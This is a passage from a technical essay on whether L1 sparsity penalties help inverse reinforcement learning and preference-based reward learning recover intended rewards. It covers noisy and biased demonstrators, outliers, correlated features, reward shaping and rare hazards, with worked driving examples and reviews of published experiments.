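| 0.25 | 0.553 | 0 | 359 |

With several features, exact matching would shrink all the weights by the same factor. The L1 penalty instead tends to remove the weakest preferences first, so a careless demonstrator's reward looks sparser than it is.

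Accounting for the demonstrator's carelessness in the model doesn't fix this. With a fixed Laplace prior on $w$, the penalty of $1/(\eta b)$ on $\eta w$ grows as $\eta$ falls. For a small positive weight on a yes/no feature with a baseline of one half, the gap is about $\eta w/4$ and the slack is $1/(m\eta b)$. The estimated weight therefore stays at zero until $m$ reaches about $4/(\eta^2 b w)$, so halving $\eta$ still quadruples the number of trips. This is reasonable from a Bayesian point of view, because careless choices carry less information.

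Perdikis (2023), in *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, tested random errors on a 5 × 5 grid, using maximum-entropy IRL without an L1 penalty. Each run had 200 trajectories, and at every step the demonstrator took a random action with probability $p$. The learned reward still led to the goal in every run for $p$ below 0.7, and in 83 of 100 runs at 0.8. At 0.8, the reward differed from the one learned from clean demonstrations by about 120% on average. Random errors can therefore distort the size of rewards, which an L1 penalty acts on, long before they ruin the resulting behaviour.

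Wrong labels have a similar effect on reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Their usual likelihood is the trajectory model with two options. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were randomly swapped for one model and 33% for another. Unlike lowering $\eta$, swapping labels shrinks strong preferences by a larger factor than weak ones, because if a fraction $q$ of labels is wrong, the log odds of a reported preference can't exceed $\log((1-q)/q)$, which is 1.6 at 16%.

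People can also be careful about some features and careless about others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own coefficient $\eta_j$, so the likelihood depends only on the products $\eta_j w_j$. In their example, someone shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances, although she wants the robot to stay away from it. If $\eta_j$ is near zero for the laptop, her demonstrations look the same as those of someone who doesn't care about the laptop, and an L1 penalty would set its weight to zero in both cases.

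Merker and colleagues instead have the robot look for features that vary unusually widely across the demonstrations, say which ones it is uncertain about, and request new demonstrations that focus on them. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered the reward significantly better than random questions or passive data collection. Their approach also reveals a drawback of setting each feature's slack in proportion to its standard deviation. The features that a demonstrator neglected tend to vary most, so they get the largest slack.

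### Why outliers need a slack that doesn't shrink

Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of the $m$ trajectories comes from someone with a different goal. Compare the data with what the analyst would have had if the intended demonstrator had produced every trajectory. Replacing one trajectory changes the average of a feature between 0 and 1 by at most $1/m$. Replacing $\rho m$ of them changes it by at most

$$\rho m \times \frac{1}{m} = \rho.$$

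If a slack of $\varepsilon$ covers the sampling error in clean data, a slack of $\varepsilon + \rho$ is large enough for the contaminated data. The same proof then bounds the excess loss by $2(\varepsilon + \rho)\|w^*\|_1$. More data shrink $\varepsilon$ but not $\rho$.

With 100 features and a million demonstrations, the sampling slack at 95% confidence is only 0.002, but 10% outliers raise the total to 0.102. If the absolute values of the true weights sum to 3, the bound on the excess loss rises from 0.012 to 0.61. A real preference is also certain to keep a nonzero weight under the penalty only if it moves its feature's average by more than about $2\rho$ from what the rest of the model predicts.

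Outliers can cause trouble without doing the worst possible damage. Suppose the driver's brother borrows her car for one trip in ten and always parks in a central, uncovered car park. She chooses covered car parks 70% of the time and doesn't care whether they are central. Recording more trips only brings the averages closer to 0.63 for "covered" and 0.55 for "central".

| Slack | Weight for covered (true value 0.847) | Weight for central (true value 0) |
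|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.532 | 0.201 |
| 0.05 | 0.323 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.120 | 0 |

The penalty can remove the false preference for central car parks, but it also shrinks the real preference, which the brother's trips had already weakened. As trips accumulate, a Laplace prior with a fixed scale stops removing the false preference. With $b = 0.5$, the slack falls below 0.05 after 40 trips, and "central" then tends to get a positive weight.

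Perdikis also tested outliers, using trajectories that took a random wrong action at about half of their steps. The error in the reward grew roughly in proportion to the share of outliers, as the calculation above would suggest. It was just over 60% when four fifths of the trajectories were outliers, and the learned reward still led to the goal every time. These outliers were mild, however, because they followed the optimal policy at their other steps and headed for the same goal.

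### Mistakes that demonstrators share

If the driver wrongly believes that covered car parks are cheaper, she will be more likely to choose them on every trip. No single trajectory looks unusual, and the effect on her choices doesn't shrink with more data. The mistake therefore appears in the learned reward as a preference for covered car parks. An L1 penalty removes this false preference only if its effect is smaller than the slack, and it would also remove a real preference with an effect of the same size.

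Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model this by giving demonstrator $i$ a personal coefficient $\eta_i$ and the weights $w + d_i$, where $d_i$ is a personal bias. Only the product $\eta_i(w + d_i)$ affects behaviour, so one person's demonstrations can't separate $w$ from $d_i$. Pooling everyone's data and matching the averages doesn't separate them either. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the resulting policy earns exactly the demonstrators' average return under the true reward.

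Their method fits $w$ and the biases together. In gridworlds with five demonstrators, it performed 30% better on average than maximum-entropy IRL. But they drew the biases independently from a Gaussian centred on zero, so the biases tended to cancel across demonstrators. The method would have attributed a bias shared by all five to $w$. In their larger experiments, they discouraged large biases with a squared penalty. An L1 penalty on $d_i$ would encode the assumption that each person misjudges only a few features, but they didn't try one.

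Perdikis found that shared mistakes harm behaviour more than random ones. When all 200 trajectories in a run came from the same slightly distorted policy, some learned rewards failed to lead to the goal, even though the distortion affected only 5% of state-action pairs. Yet the rewards differed from the clean ones by at most about 35%, much less than with random errors.

Adding more demonstrators doesn't help if most of them make the same mistake. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) built a 20 × 20 grid with 20 useful shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew about only one. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward. For maximum-entropy IRL, this error was 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with twenty. For their own method, it fell from 0.389 to 0.043, because the method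 allows each demonstrator to be suboptimal by up to a stated amount and keeps only the rewards compatible with all of them. The method needs a trustworthy limit on each demonstrator's suboptimality, which a sparsity preference doesn't supply.

Sparsity could in principle help when the model of behaviour is wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a sufficient condition for this: the true reward is probably sparse, the algorithm returns a sparse reward whenever one fits, and any sparse reward that fits under the wrong model is equivalent to the true one for the analyst's purpose. The driver's belief about prices violates the last requirement, because an incorrect reward with a single nonzero weight on "covered" fits her behaviour perfectly.

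### A Laplace prior on the noise

The outlier problem suggests a different place to look for sparsity. Most reward weights may be nonzero, yet most of the demonstrations may be reliable. In 2014, Zheng, Liu and Ni, in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, put a Laplace prior on the noise for this reason. Their method extends Ramachandran and Amir's by giving each observed action its own rationality coefficient:

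$$\eta = e^{-\gamma^2}.$$

If $\gamma = 0$, the action has a reliability of 1. As $\gamma$ moves away from zero in either direction, the reliability falls towards 0, where the action looks like a random pick and says nothing about the reward. The Laplace prior on $\gamma$ has a peak at zero, which favours reliable actions, and heavy tails, which leave room for a few very unreliable ones. (Zheng and colleagues print the prior's rate as $\beta^2$, but their algorithm implies a rate of $\beta$, or a scale of $b = 1/\beta$.)

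The Laplace prior's corner makes the posterior of $\gamma$ awkward to sample, so they follow Park and Casella in treating the prior as a mixture of Gaussians whose variance $\tau$ has an exponential distribution. Once $\tau$ is fixed, the prior on $\gamma$ is smooth.

They then use expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and updating the parameters that depend on them:

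1. Start with a guess at the reward.
2. For each action, approximate the posterior of $\gamma$ using a Gaussian prior with variance $1/a$, and estimate the average of $\gamma^2$ by importance sampling. Then set $a = \beta/\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2]}$ and repeat until both numbers settle.
3. Compute each action's expected reliability, $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\gamma^2}]$.
4. Sample rewards with Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, giving less influence to unreliable actions, and take their mean as the new reward. Return to step 2 until the reward stops changing.

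Step 2 reinforces itself. An action that looks bad under the current reward gets a large average $\gamma^2$, which lowers $a$ and widens the prior, so the action's reliability can fall further. Zheng and colleagues report that Step 2 usually took fewer than ten rounds, with fewer than 80 samples on average.

Averaging over $\gamma$ is essential here. The curve $e^{-\gamma^2}$ is flat at $\gamma = 0$, so a tiny move away from zero barely changes the likelihood but lowers the prior in proportion to the distance. Zero is therefore a local peak of the posterior even for a plainly bad action, and a MAP search that started there would stay there and treat every demonstration as reliable. The drawback of averaging is that no expected reliability is exactly 1, so the method downweights suspicious actions without producing an exactly sparse set of them.

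### Gridworlds and Shenzhen taxis

Zheng and colleagues compared their method with standard Bayesian IRL, which treats every action as equally reliable, and with a version of their own model with a Gaussian prior on $\gamma$. They first used simulated gridworlds of various sizes. The demonstrator's reliability was around 0.1 in 10% of the trajectories and around 0.9 in the rest. For this experiment, the model assigned one reliability to all the actions in a trajectory.

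The Laplace version did best on all four measures: error in the reward, ranking of actions, the ratio of normal trajectories' estimated reliability to that of anomalous ones, and how well the reliability estimates separated the two groups. Standard Bayesian IRL did poorly on all four.

The simulation suited the model because its anomalous demonstrators were careless but pursued the same reward as everyone else, which is what a low $\eta$ describes. It included neither of Zheng and colleagues' motivating examples, which are new taxi drivers with wrong ideas about road costs and dishonest drivers who take detours on purpose.

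The comparison with the Gaussian prior is also less informative than it looks. The Gaussian was chosen to have the same density at zero as the Laplace prior, which gives it less than a third of the variance. To see how much this matters, one can use the paper's setting of $\beta^2 = 1.5$ to calculate the expected reliability of a person who picks the better or the worse of two actions whose values differ by 5.

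| Prior on $\gamma$ | Picks the better action | Picks the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian, same density at zero | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Gaussian, same variance | 0.59 | 0.16 |

The Laplace prior separates the two people much better than the narrow Gaussian, but only slightly better than a Gaussian of equal variance. Much of the reported advantage may therefore come from allowing larger values of $\gamma$ rather than from the Laplace shape.

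The second experiment used real taxi routes from a region of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. Zheng and colleagues selected over 3,000 trajectories and held out 15% for testing, using only trips with passengers for the test set. About 10% of the training trajectories came from empty taxis or were obvious detours labelled by people. These are better outliers than the simulated ones because a driver looking for passengers has a different goal from one carrying them.

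Their method predicted the held-out routes more confidently than the other two. On a typical route, it gave the driver's actions an average probability of about 96%. It was also the best at picking out the empty taxis in data from four days. Its performance was fairly stable for $\beta^2$ between 0.5 and 4, but could get worse at the high end, where the prior allows fewer large deviations. The true costs of the roads are unknown, so this experiment can test predictions and outlier detection but not whether the method learned the right reward.

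Neither experiment tests a preference for sparse rewards. Zheng and colleagues drew the simulated rewards from a Gaussian, so nearly every state had a nonzero reward, and they applied the Laplace prior only to $\gamma$. Their results are sometimes relevant to an analyst who expects a few bad trajectories, but they are not evidence for an L1 penalty on reward weights.

### Sparse noise in recent work

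Later work has continued to model the noise as sparse. As of December 2026, no published IRL experiment seems to have added outliers or bias to demonstrations and compared results with and without an L1 penalty on the reward weights. The closest tests of sparse noise are in preference-based reward learning, where people compare two trajectories or two answers.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a shift $\delta_i$ to the reward difference in each comparison and put an L1 penalty on the shifts. If $M_i$ is the learned reward of the preferred option minus that of the other, the best shift is

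$$\delta_i = \max\big(\log(1/\lambda - 1) - M_i,\ 0\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty per comparison. A comparison that strongly contradicts the reward would normally pull on it with a force close to 1, and the shift caps that force at $\lambda$. Outliers therefore lose some of their influence but not all of it.

They prove a bound on the reward error that includes a term proportional to $s/n$, where $s$ of the $n$ comparisons are corrupt. If a fixed share is corrupt, this term doesn't shrink with more data, and neither does the extra slack of $\rho$. However, the theorem is little evidence that the penalty helps, because it uses a strength equivalent to $\lambda = 1$, at which every estimated shift is zero and the method reduces to maximum likelihood with bounded rewards.

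The experiments are more encouraging, as the shifts improved the average return in 26 of 27 cases across three simulated robots, three types of error and three error rates. But returns stayed low in the hardest cases. When the clearest quarter of comparisons had the wrong label, one robot earned 21% of the return it could get with the true reward with the shifts, and 9% without them.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) replaces the L1 penalty with one that flattens out for large deviations, so that the method can fully reverse a label it estimates is very likely wrong. The paper proves that the method can recover the direction of the true preferences even when a fixed fraction of labels is wrong. The proof requires a linear model, a reasonable starting estimate and reward differences that grow with the amount of data.

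They also prove a limit on any such method. Suppose the analyst knows the true reward and wants to tell whether someone has flipped a single label, when the prior probability of a flip is 1/2. If the two options differ in reward by $d$, the best possible test is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. For the commuter's two routes, which differ by 0.85, this error probability is 30%. One ordinary choice is therefore weak evidence about its own reliability. Assigning one reliability to a whole trajectory, as Zheng and colleagues did in their simulations, helps because it combines evidence from many actions.

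An apparent outlier may also be a sensible decision based on information the analyst doesn't have. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who choose a treatment according to blood pressure, which the dataset doesn't record. Standard IRL would treat some of the doctors' choices as mistakes. Benac and colleagues first fit one shared reward to all the data with a maximum-causal-entropy model. They then hold that reward fixed and look for small, L1-penalized changes to it in each trajectory that would make the doctors' actions look near-optimal.

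In their experiments, these changes were larger when more information was missing. The L1 penalty here measures how much the shared reward leaves unexplained. It doesn't protect that reward from outliers, because the first step has already fitted the reward to every trajectory.

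## Whether the sparse reward is the intended one

A reward can predict a driver's choices well and still be wrong about what she wants. The argument that a sparse reward is probably the intended one needs three premises:

1. The demonstrator's true reward depends on only a few things.
2. The analyst's features describe those things with only a few nonzero weights.
3. Among the rewards that fit, the L1 penalty keeps the right features.

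Any of these can fail while the others hold, and a good fit to the demonstrations usually doesn't reveal the failure.

### Do people want few things?

True rewards are most likely to be sparse in tasks that somebody designed, such as a race with a finish line and a penalty for leaving the track. A reward that covers everything a person values is much less likely to be sparse. The commuter would take a long detour to avoid hitting a cyclist, but her choices can't show this if neither of her roads has cyclists. One or two features may be enough to explain which road she takes, even if her full reward has dozens. A sparse estimate then describes only the features that mattered to her choice between those two roads.

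Zeros in the fitted reward aren't evidence of a sparse true reward either. For the driver who has a slight preference about each of 100 car park features, a slack of 0.10 would set roughly 85 of the fitted weights to zero after 100 trips, although none of the true weights is zero.

### Sparse in which features?

Any reward is sparse in some set of features, because an analyst could make the reward itself a feature. So the second premise is a claim about the features the analyst chose. Baimukashev and colleagues point out that in continuous state spaces the raw state variables are too limited to serve as features, and that nobody knows in general which features are good. They use polynomials instead, which show how arbitrary sparsity can be.

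Suppose a robot on a rail wants to be at position 3, with reward

$$-(x-3)^2 = -x^2 + 6x - 9.$$

If all trajectories have the same length, the constant doesn't matter, which leaves the reward with two nonzero weights and an L1 norm of 7. If the analyst measures position from the target instead, the reward has one nonzero weight and a norm of 1. If the zero mark is ten units from the target, the norm is 21. The robot's preference is the same in all three cases.

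Recombining features can also change which reward the L1 penalty selects. The commuter's behaviour fits a reward that penalises only minutes and one that favours only turns. If the analyst adds a third feature, "hassle", equal to minutes plus turns, a weight of −0.42 on hassle fits her record exactly as well. If the analyst also scales every feature to the same spread, all three rewards have the same L1 norm. But the hassle-only reward predicts that she takes the new ring road on only 2% of mornings, far less often than either of the others predicts. Without the hassle feature, this reward would need two nonzero weights and would look like the most complicated of the three.

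Shehab and colleagues avoid naming the features in advance, and their experiments are the best available evidence that the choice of what to assume is sparse matters. In one gridworld experiment, the rewards changed five times, and every state and action had its own random reward. In another experiment on the same grid, only a "home" cell and a "water" cell had rewards, but the sizes of both rewards drifted at every step.

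| Assumption | Reward with five changes | Home and water |
|---|---|---|
| Few states have nonzero rewards | False | True |
| The reward rarely changes | True | False |
| Features needed | Six | Two |

An L1 penalty on state rewards would therefore suit the second task but fit the first badly. Shehab and colleagues matched the assumption to the task. For the first, they looked for the reward with the fewest changes, working backwards from the last step and extending each interval for as long as a constant reward could explain the policy. The method needed the largest set of trajectories to get either the number of changes or their timing exactly right.

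For the home and water task, Shehab and colleagues arranged the rewards as a matrix with one column per time step and minimised its nuclear norm, which favours matrices built from few features. This recovered the two true features, but the method determines only the space they span, so any two independent mixtures of "home" and "water" would be equally valid answers. Shehab and colleagues aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, which an analyst can't do without knowing the true features.

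They then tested whether the learned rewards transferred to two new grids, one with added barriers and one with cells that are hard to leave. The table gives the average log-likelihood of behaviour that is optimal for the true reward, so higher is better.

| Source of the policy | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, reused unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
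| Maximum-entropy IRL, constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Earlier method for drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |

Maximum-entropy IRL received the true features and still did worse on both grids than reusing the old policy. It had to assume a reward that never changes, and no choice of weights could correct for that. The comparison favours the low-rank method, since Shehab and colleagues generated a reward that satisfied its assumption. They didn't test either of their assumptions on the other assumption's task, so the results don't show how badly a method does when its assumption is wrong.

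### When features are correlated

Even if the analyst has supplied the right features along with many irrelevant ones, the method may not select the right ones. In a footnote about their bird models, Dudík and colleagues warn that if two environmental variables are identical and only one affects the species, maximum entropy cannot determine which one does and may easily select the wrong one.

The same thing happens if every covered car park also has security cameras. A driver who wants cameras may get a weight of 0.405 on "covered" and zero on "cameras". The model then predicts that she will choose a covered car park without cameras over an open one at odds of three to two, even though she doesn't care about the roof. Observing more trips to the existing car parks would not correct this.

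Exact duplicates are an obvious trap, but imperfect correlation can also mislead the penalty. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when lasso regression finds the right set of features as data accumulate. Let $C$ be the correlation matrix of the features, $R$ the relevant ones, $I$ the irrelevant ones, and $s$ the signs of the true weights. Up to a technicality about equality, the lasso succeeds if and only if every entry of

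$$\big|\,C_{IR}\,C_{RR}^{-1}\,s\,\big|$$

is below 1. They call this the irrepresentable condition. To check it for one irrelevant feature, regress that feature on the relevant ones, reverse the sign of each coefficient whose true weight is negative, and add up the results. The total has to lie between −1 and 1.

Zhao and Yu's example has three variables and translates easily into driving. Suppose traffic lights and hills vary independently between routes, and braking depends on both:

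$$\text{braking} = \tfrac23\,\text{lights} + \tfrac23\,\text{hills} + \tfrac13\,\text{other},$$

with everything scaled to a variance of 1. A driver dislikes lights (weight −2) and hills (weight −3) but doesn't mind braking. The total for braking is −4/3, so the condition fails. One unit of weight on braking does the work of two thirds of a unit on each of the others, so it replaces 4/3 units of penalty with 1. For a small enough shift, that saving outweighs the loss of fit.

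In Zhao and Yu's simulation with 1,000 observations, the lasso selected the irrelevant variable first and never dropped it as the penalty weakened. If the two true weights have opposite signs, the irrelevant variable's associations with the two relevant variables cancel, and the lasso can find the right pair. So whether the penalty selects the right variables depends partly on the preferences the analyst is trying to learn.

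However, the mistake may be small. With unlimited data, a loss of half the mean squared error and an L1 penalty of strength 0.10, the weights are −1.7 for lights, −2.7 for hills and −0.3 for braking. The false weight on braking is three times the penalty strength, so it shrinks as the analyst reduces the penalty but never reaches exactly zero. This is acceptable if the analyst only wants approximate weights, but anyone who reads the nonzero weights as a list of what the driver cares about will get the list wrong.

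The condition is guaranteed to hold when all correlations are well below $1/(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the number of relevant features. This limit is 1/3 for two relevant features and 1/9 for five. The condition can also hold with larger correlations, so Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices and counted how many satisfied it. With 8 features, two of them relevant, 73% did. With 64 features, 16 of them relevant, only 4% did. In another simulation, with 32 variables, five of them relevant, 67 of 100 random designs violated the condition. When the violation was large, the lasso had little chance of finding the right set, even with the penalty strength chosen in hindsight. Random matrices may not resemble road networks, but road features such as minutes, miles and fuel tend to be correlated.

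Maximum-entropy models have a similar condition. Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, studied L1-penalised estimation in a related exponential model and stated their conditions using the Fisher information matrix instead of the correlations. In the trajectory model, this matrix is the covariance of the trajectories' feature totals under the true reward. An analyst can therefore make the condition easier to meet by choosing where to collect demonstrations, for instance on roads where lights and hills don't both lead to braking.

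Stability selection is a statistical remedy. It refits the model on many random subsamples and keeps the features that are selected often. *A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection* (2020) discusses it and notes that the lasso tends to pick one or a few of several highly correlated variables at random. If "covered" and "cameras" are near-duplicates and each appears in about half of the fits, the analyst learns that the choice between them is arbitrary. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) first transforms the features to remove their correlations. It proves that the lasso's condition then holds, provided that no feature is an exact combination of others and that each relevant feature comes before the irrelevant ones correlated with it. The method has to estimate this order, so it must already work out much of what the analyst wanted to find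 out.

The learned reward may be wrong even if selection keeps exactly the right features. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studied neural reward models trained on comparisons, but didn't test an L1 penalty. In a simulated reaching task, the true reward depended on the distance to a target and the size of the action, while joint angles and velocities were distractors. Removing distractors generally improved the results. It didn't help in a task where a robot feeds a person. The main misleading correlation there involved the distance from spoon to target, which belongs in the true reward, so a penalty that removed every irrelevant feature would not have fixed the problem.

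Two different goals can also both be sparse. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right and agents can confuse collecting it with running right. A reward for either goal needs only one nonzero weight.

### Rewards that differ only in when they pay

A corridor has positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, with the goal at 3. An agent at position 0 can either refuse the task and receive a fixed reward of zero, or walk until it reaches the goal, possibly turning back a few times. There is no discounting, and each kind of step has its own weight. Reward A is 3 on the last step and 0 on every other step. Reward B is 1 for each step forward and −1 for each step back.

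| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −1 |
| L1 norm | 3 | 5 |

Every completed trajectory totals 3 under both rewards, so they give identical predictions and no number of completed trajectories can distinguish them. The L1 penalty selects A whichever is true, because A has the smallest norm of all the rewards that predict the same behaviour. The agent can undo a step in the middle of the corridor, so any reward for that step requires an equal negative reward for going back. The last step can't be undone, so rewarding it doesn't require this.

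(The option to refuse is necessary. Without it, every available trajectory would total 3, and the penalty would prefer a reward of zero everywhere.)

Reward A suits someone who needs a parcel delivered, while reward B suits someone moving a patient away from a fire, where every step helps. The difference matters when there is only time for two steps, and the agent can refuse to move, step forward and back, or take two steps forward. Under A, all three options are worth zero, so the trajectory model gives each a probability of one third. Under B, taking two steps forward is worth 2 and has a probability of 79%. A learner that infers A from the rescuer's behavior will therefore usually fail to move the patient.

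If A is true but the learner has inferred B, it sets off with a parcel it can't deliver. With a cost of half a unit per step, it expects a net gain of 1 but loses 1.

The two rewards differ by potential shaping, where the potential equals the agent's position everywhere except at the goal, where it is zero. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) states that in finite tasks the potential must be zero wherever an episode can end. The shorter task breaks this rule, because an agent stopped at position 2 ends with a potential of 2. The easiest way to distinguish the rewards is therefore to watch an interrupted task. If a demonstrator takes two steps forward knowing that there is no time for a third, the odds shift towards B by a factor of 2.4.

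Here too, the analyst's choice of features can reverse which reward the penalty favors. If the only two features are "reached the goal" and "net steps forward", A needs a weight of 3 on the first and B needs a weight of 1 on the second, so the penalty now favors B.

Jenner and Gleave make good use of the same preference without claiming that it finds the true reward. They take an already learned reward, search all its shaped versions for the one with the smallest average absolute value, and show that version to a person. On a 10 × 10 grid, they started with a reward of 1 at a single goal and disguised it with three kinds of shaping. The search recovered something close to the original each time. It also did well on a reward for following a diagonal path, which is simple but not sparse. The search would have returned the same output if the designer had wanted one of the disguised versions,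 but this is harmless for Jenner and Gleave's purpose because all the versions lead to the same optimal behaviour in the full task.

Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons on the same grids, however, stayed noisy after the search for the sparsest equivalent reward, so shaping didn't account for all their errors. The search can't correct a learned reward that isn't equivalent to the right one, because it only chooses among rewards equivalent to the learned one.

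Reward A rewards only the end, while B also rewards the means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage confusing the two can do in a task that never stops. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, reaches a goal with reward $M$, and then returns to the common state. Suppose that $M$ is 20 and that leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. Repeating the cycle earns about 0.19 per step, the best possible average. If the learned reward in the intermediate state is +1 instead of −1, the best policy under it is to stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

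Sparsity does not favor the true rewards here, although rewarding only ends seems sparser. The true rewards of the three states are 0, −1 and 20, and the mistaken ones are 0, 1 and 20, so both sets have the same number of nonzero entries and the same L1 norm.

The penalty also wouldn't fix the cause that Marklund and colleagues identify. People often judge a short piece of behaviour partly by where it is likely to lead, while standard methods assume they judge it only by the rewards already collected. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons between single steps, a standard method learns the long-run value of each state, plus a constant, as the reward. A very weak L1 penalty could change only the constant, which doesn't affect the best policy.

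### Rare hazards

The most worrying kind of false zero is on something the demonstrator carefully avoids. Suppose that 5% of baseline trajectories go through a flooded underpass and that none of the demonstrations do. With a slack of 0.10, the baseline's 5% is already close enough to the observed 0%, so the weight is zero and the learned reward is indifferent to the flood. If 30% of baseline trajectories used the underpass, and this feature were independent of the others, the weight would be

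$$\log\frac{0.10/0.90}{0.30/0.70} \approx -1.35.$$

Even then, the model predicts that the driver goes through the flood on one trip in ten. Relaxed matching always returns the weakest aversion that the slack allows, because it stays as close to the baseline as possible.

A model that samples routes would enter the 5% underpass about as often as the baseline does, but a planner that looks for the best route may enter it every time. If the underpass saves a minute and the reward has a negative weight on minutes, the planner will drive into the water. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, the things a person values compete for limited resources, and an agent optimises a reward that covers only some of them. If the agent settles on a final state, everything the reward leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level.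 Their designers omit things because nobody can list everything that matters, whereas an L1 penalty can also omit things the designers did list.

One remedy is to allow less slack for hazards than for other features. The number of demonstrations limits how small that slack can be. If none of $m$ trajectories goes through the flood, the 95% upper limit on the driver's true rate of doing so is $1 - 0.05^{1/m}$. Using this limit as the slack gives the following weights for the underpass with a 5% baseline.

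| Demonstrations, none flooded | Slack | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.030 | −0.55 |
| 300 | 0.010 | −1.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | −2.86 |

With 20 demonstrations, a zero weight on flooding is a defensible reading of the evidence, since a driver who ignored flooding would avoid the underpass by luck 36% of the time. It is still a poor basis for action, because a mistake about a flood does far more harm than a mistake about a left turn, and neither the likelihood nor the penalty accounts for that difference.

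An analyst who knows that drivers dislike floods can forbid a positive weight, but this doesn't help here because zero is still allowed. A stronger approach is to move the peak of the Laplace prior from 0 to, say, −2, which makes the penalty proportional to $|w+2|$. In the relaxed-matching form, this is equivalent to starting from a baseline that already avoids floods. The weight then stays at −2 unless the demonstrations contradict it. This default is safer than 0, but it is also hard to change. With a slack of 0.10, even a driver who went through the underpass on one trip in ten wouldn't move the weight.

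Floods need no special treatment if the planner keeps the full posterior. With 20 demonstrations and an ordinary Laplace prior with $b = 0.5$, which matches the slack of 0.10, the MAP weight is zero. But there is a 71% chance that the weight is negative, the posterior mean is −0.36, and the average over the worst 5% of the posterior is about −2.1. A planner that uses the mean will accept a short delay to avoid the underpass, and a cautious planner that uses the worst-5% average will accept a much longer one.

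Sparsity makes a reward easier for a person to check, even if none of the three premises holds. A person can read a reward with six nonzero weights, along with the list of features that got zero. Most drivers would object if they saw a weight of zero on flooded underpasses, but they might not notice a weight of −0.02 among 300 others. This check works only for hazards that the analyst included as features.
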